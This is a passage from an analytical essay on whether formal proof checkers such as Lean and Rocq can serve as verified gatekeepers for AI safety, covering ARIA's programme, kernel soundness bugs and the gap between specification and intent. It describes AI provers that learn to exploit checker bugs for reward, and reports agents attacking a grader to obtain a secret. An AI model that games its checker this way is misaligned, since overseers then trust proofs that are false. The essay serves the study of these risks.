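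ARIA's programme has since moved towards narrower goals. Dalrymple, its first director, had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that there was little point in funding a team to train specialised ones. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple then became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. Ammann plans to move £18 million to building verification tools and concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading candidate was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

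Other research agendas also include this more modest version. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says formal verification can't remove every risk but expects it to secure many vulnerable components, for example by proving that an agent can reach only approved systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees can cover just some modules of a system, which leaves less of the system for people to control.

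Even the narrower programme depends on its checker. Ammann wants a database of proofs in which every stored theorem is true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". He wants it to check proofs in parallel and to add new results without rechecking old ones. Such a database could be very useful, but time-saving features, such as Rocq's fast evaluators and Lean's store of earlier comparisons, have often caused soundness bugs. Ammann also says the checker should stay small. Keeping it small and fast will be difficult unless a slower, simpler program rechecks the important results.

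### From a failure rate to a search

If a checker wrongly accepts a proportion p of bad proofs, the chance that it rejects all n bad proofs in a random sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees the checker reject them all can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. The limit of one error in 2.7 million for SMT solvers, mentioned earlier, came from this rule with n = 8 million.

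Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. The rule of three gives a weaker limit, at 95% confidence, of three failures per million miles. A car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without one.

The rule also assumes that future inputs resemble the test inputs. The same researchers warn that people may start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. With a proof checker, the change can be much greater, because an AI system that earns a reward for every accepted proof will come to produce whatever the checker accepts. Here is an invented example:

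1. A checker wrongly accepts one in 10 million of the bad proofs that a certain AI system tends to write.
2. A tester tries a million of them. There is a 90% chance that the checker rejects them all, and the tester correctly concludes that the error rate is below three in a million.
3. Training begins. In each round the AI system writes 32 proofs for each of 100,000 very hard theorems, and nearly all of its 3.2 million attempts are bad. After ten rounds, there is a 96% chance that the checker has accepted at least one of them.
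4. That proof earns a reward, so the system writes more like it. If their share doubles each round, 20 rounds take it from one in 10 million to about one in 10.

The tester's limit was correct for the system sampled, but training then produced a different system. The AI system in this example need not understand what it is doing or intend any harm. The effect would be worst on theorems that the system can't prove validly, because only false proofs would then earn a reward.

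The starting rate in the example may be far too high for a real kernel. Kumar's false proof needed a definition that ordinary Lean code can't produce, so a model that writes ordinary proofs would almost never hit the bug by accident. This may be why the fault that DeepSeek's prover learned to exploit during training was in Lean's error reporting rather than its kernel.

But a system can search for bugs deliberately instead of hitting them by chance. Stérin's agents found seven bugs in Rocq in 72 hours. The Lean project reports that an OpenAI agent turned one of the kernel bugs fixed in August into two different exploits. Even a random error rate of one in a trillion gives little protection against such a search. A better measure is how much skill and computing time it takes to find the next bug, and both fall as models improve.

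There is some evidence that AI agents will attack the program that judges them. Kang and Kim report that in July most of OpenAI's agents cheated to obtain the secret text that counted as success, and that they attacked the grader first. OpenAI had told these agents to hack, so they were probably more willing to attack a grader than an agent asked to prove theorems would be.

ARIA makes a good argument that proof checkers are still much harder to cheat than tests. If a sorting program only has to pass tests, an AI system can write one that stores the expected answers. That program cannot have a valid proof that it sorts every possible list, because it fails on lists outside the tests. Replacing tests with proofs therefore rules out the easiest way to cheat, but an AI system could still exploit mistakes in the checker or the specification.

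A stronger AI system can look for the remaining bugs, but its failure to find any wouldn't prove that there are none. Kang and Kim derive a general form of this from Alan Turing's theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Any automatic search for safety violations that gives up at some point will miss the violations in infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the AI system that guides it. The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular checker is sound, but a search that finds nothing, even with the best model, can't replace that proof.

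### Why an imperfect checker is still useful

Defenders of the argument can answer that a checker doesn't have to be perfect, because its mistakes are unusually easy to correct. A proof doesn't change, so anyone can recheck it once the checker is fixed, as Lean Kernel Arena has in effect done for Mathlib. Approval from a human expert or an AI reviewer is harder to recheck, because the same reviewer might judge the same work differently next time.

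Rechecking proofs after a bug is found works well for mathematics, where a false theorem can be withdrawn, but less well when people act on the checker's verdict. The bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was probably in Lean for nearly three years. If a checker with such a bug decided which programs could run in a power station, a recheck three years later might come too late to prevent harm.

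Checkers can also be small and public, so anyone can inspect them and rival laboratories can try to break the same one. Kang and Kim see this sharing as the main benefit of verification. Proofs let every system rely on the same checker and the same logic, which people can study for decades, whereas without proofs each new system needs its own safety claim, supported only by its own tests. However, a single bug in a shared checker puts every system at risk at once. A second, independently written checker reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

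Finally, a bug has to be found only once, because the repair stops the exploit from working for everyone who installs the update. Developers can also block similar mistakes. In September, Lean's developers made the kernel check the induction rules it generates, which guards against undiscovered faults of this kind. Whether such repairs eventually remove bugs faster than new ones appear depends on how fast the developers add new code, as Rocq's history shows.

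### A bet on expert scrutiny

Two practitioners disagree about whether people would notice if a checker failed. The wager on LessWrong mentioned earlier is between a researcher with about eight years' experience in formal methods, who also works in security, and a programmer who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms. The researcher wins $256 for charity if, within a year of their 2026 post, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss an AI-generated proof on Lean's chat forum and three further conditions hold:

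- The proof passes Comparator.
- The proof is flawed, because it either exploits a fault in Lean or has a subtly wrong statement.
- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw.

The researcher expects this because AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and such training keeps producing models that cheat. The researcher adds that it isn't clear whether OpenAI's models found all of their Lean bugs because someone asked them to, or came across some while trying to earn rewards. The researcher has also learned from working in security that nobody can ever guarantee it.

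The programmer agrees with much of this and expects more soundness bugs and more cheating. But Lean lets experts examine a proof in many different ways, and a false proof is unlikely to look normal in all of them. For instance, the malformed definition behind the Collatz disproof causes an error when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. The programmer also thinks that the tools for such tricks are conspicuous, and that experts can study Comparator's exported file without running the author's code. The programmer worries most about a small trick inside an enormous proof, since language models can easily write 100 million lines.

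Both sides of this bet weaken the claim that oversight can end at the checker. The researcher thinks a false proof will get past the checker and then past the experts for two days. The programmer is counting on the experts to catch what the checker misses. That is a reasonable hope for a proof of a famous conjecture, but if a company's agents produce thousands of proofs a day about routine software, experienced Lean programmers won't discuss each one.

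### What a sound checker would leave open

Even a perfect checker would establish only that a statement follows from certain axioms and definitions. The axioms are less of a worry than the definitions. Kang and Kim explain why a safety proof needs only a consistent logic. If an unsafe program had a proof of safety, some run of the program would violate the specification. Working through that run step by step would prove the violation, so the logic would prove both that the program is safe and that it is not. Logicians have studied the consistency of the standard logics for a century.

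A bigger problem is whether the formal statement says what it is meant to say, though formal proofs reduce how much people have to read to check this. A post by the company noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, describes a release by OpenAI in the summer of 2026. To check whether the theorems say what OpenAI says they do, a reader has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. But the release lists its review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that only AI agents had reviewed it so far. The larger catalogue that OpenAI published in October, with about 700 manuscripts, lists its Lean versions as unchecked. Unless people read the formal statements, checking them still depends on AI systems reviewing the work of other AI systems.

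A word like "harm" has no agreed definition, as "prime number" does in mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this, and also that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the world. Engineers can specify something measurable instead, but a powerful system that optimises for the substitute may satisfy it and still cause harm. Wrong statements have already made benchmark problems far too easy, even in school and university mathematics.

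Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions disagree. People would still have to choose between the versions. If one AI system writes both the specification and the proof, the checker can confirm that the proof matches the specification, but not that the specification describes what anyone wanted. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on specifications and the assumptions around them, and devotes part of the programme to helping people write and audit them. The programme also has to deal with disagreement over specifications, since a specification can settle how much risk some people accept on behalf of others.

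Someone must also make sure that a proof is about the system that is running. A company could show a regulator a valid proof about one version of its software but run a different version. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems.

These difficulties are smallest for narrow technical properties such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", which is short enough to read and has an agreed meaning. A sound checker could settle such a claim about code from an untrusted AI system, provided that the mathematical description of the computer is accurate. "This system will not harm anyone" has no short specification that people agree on, and a checker cannot supply one.
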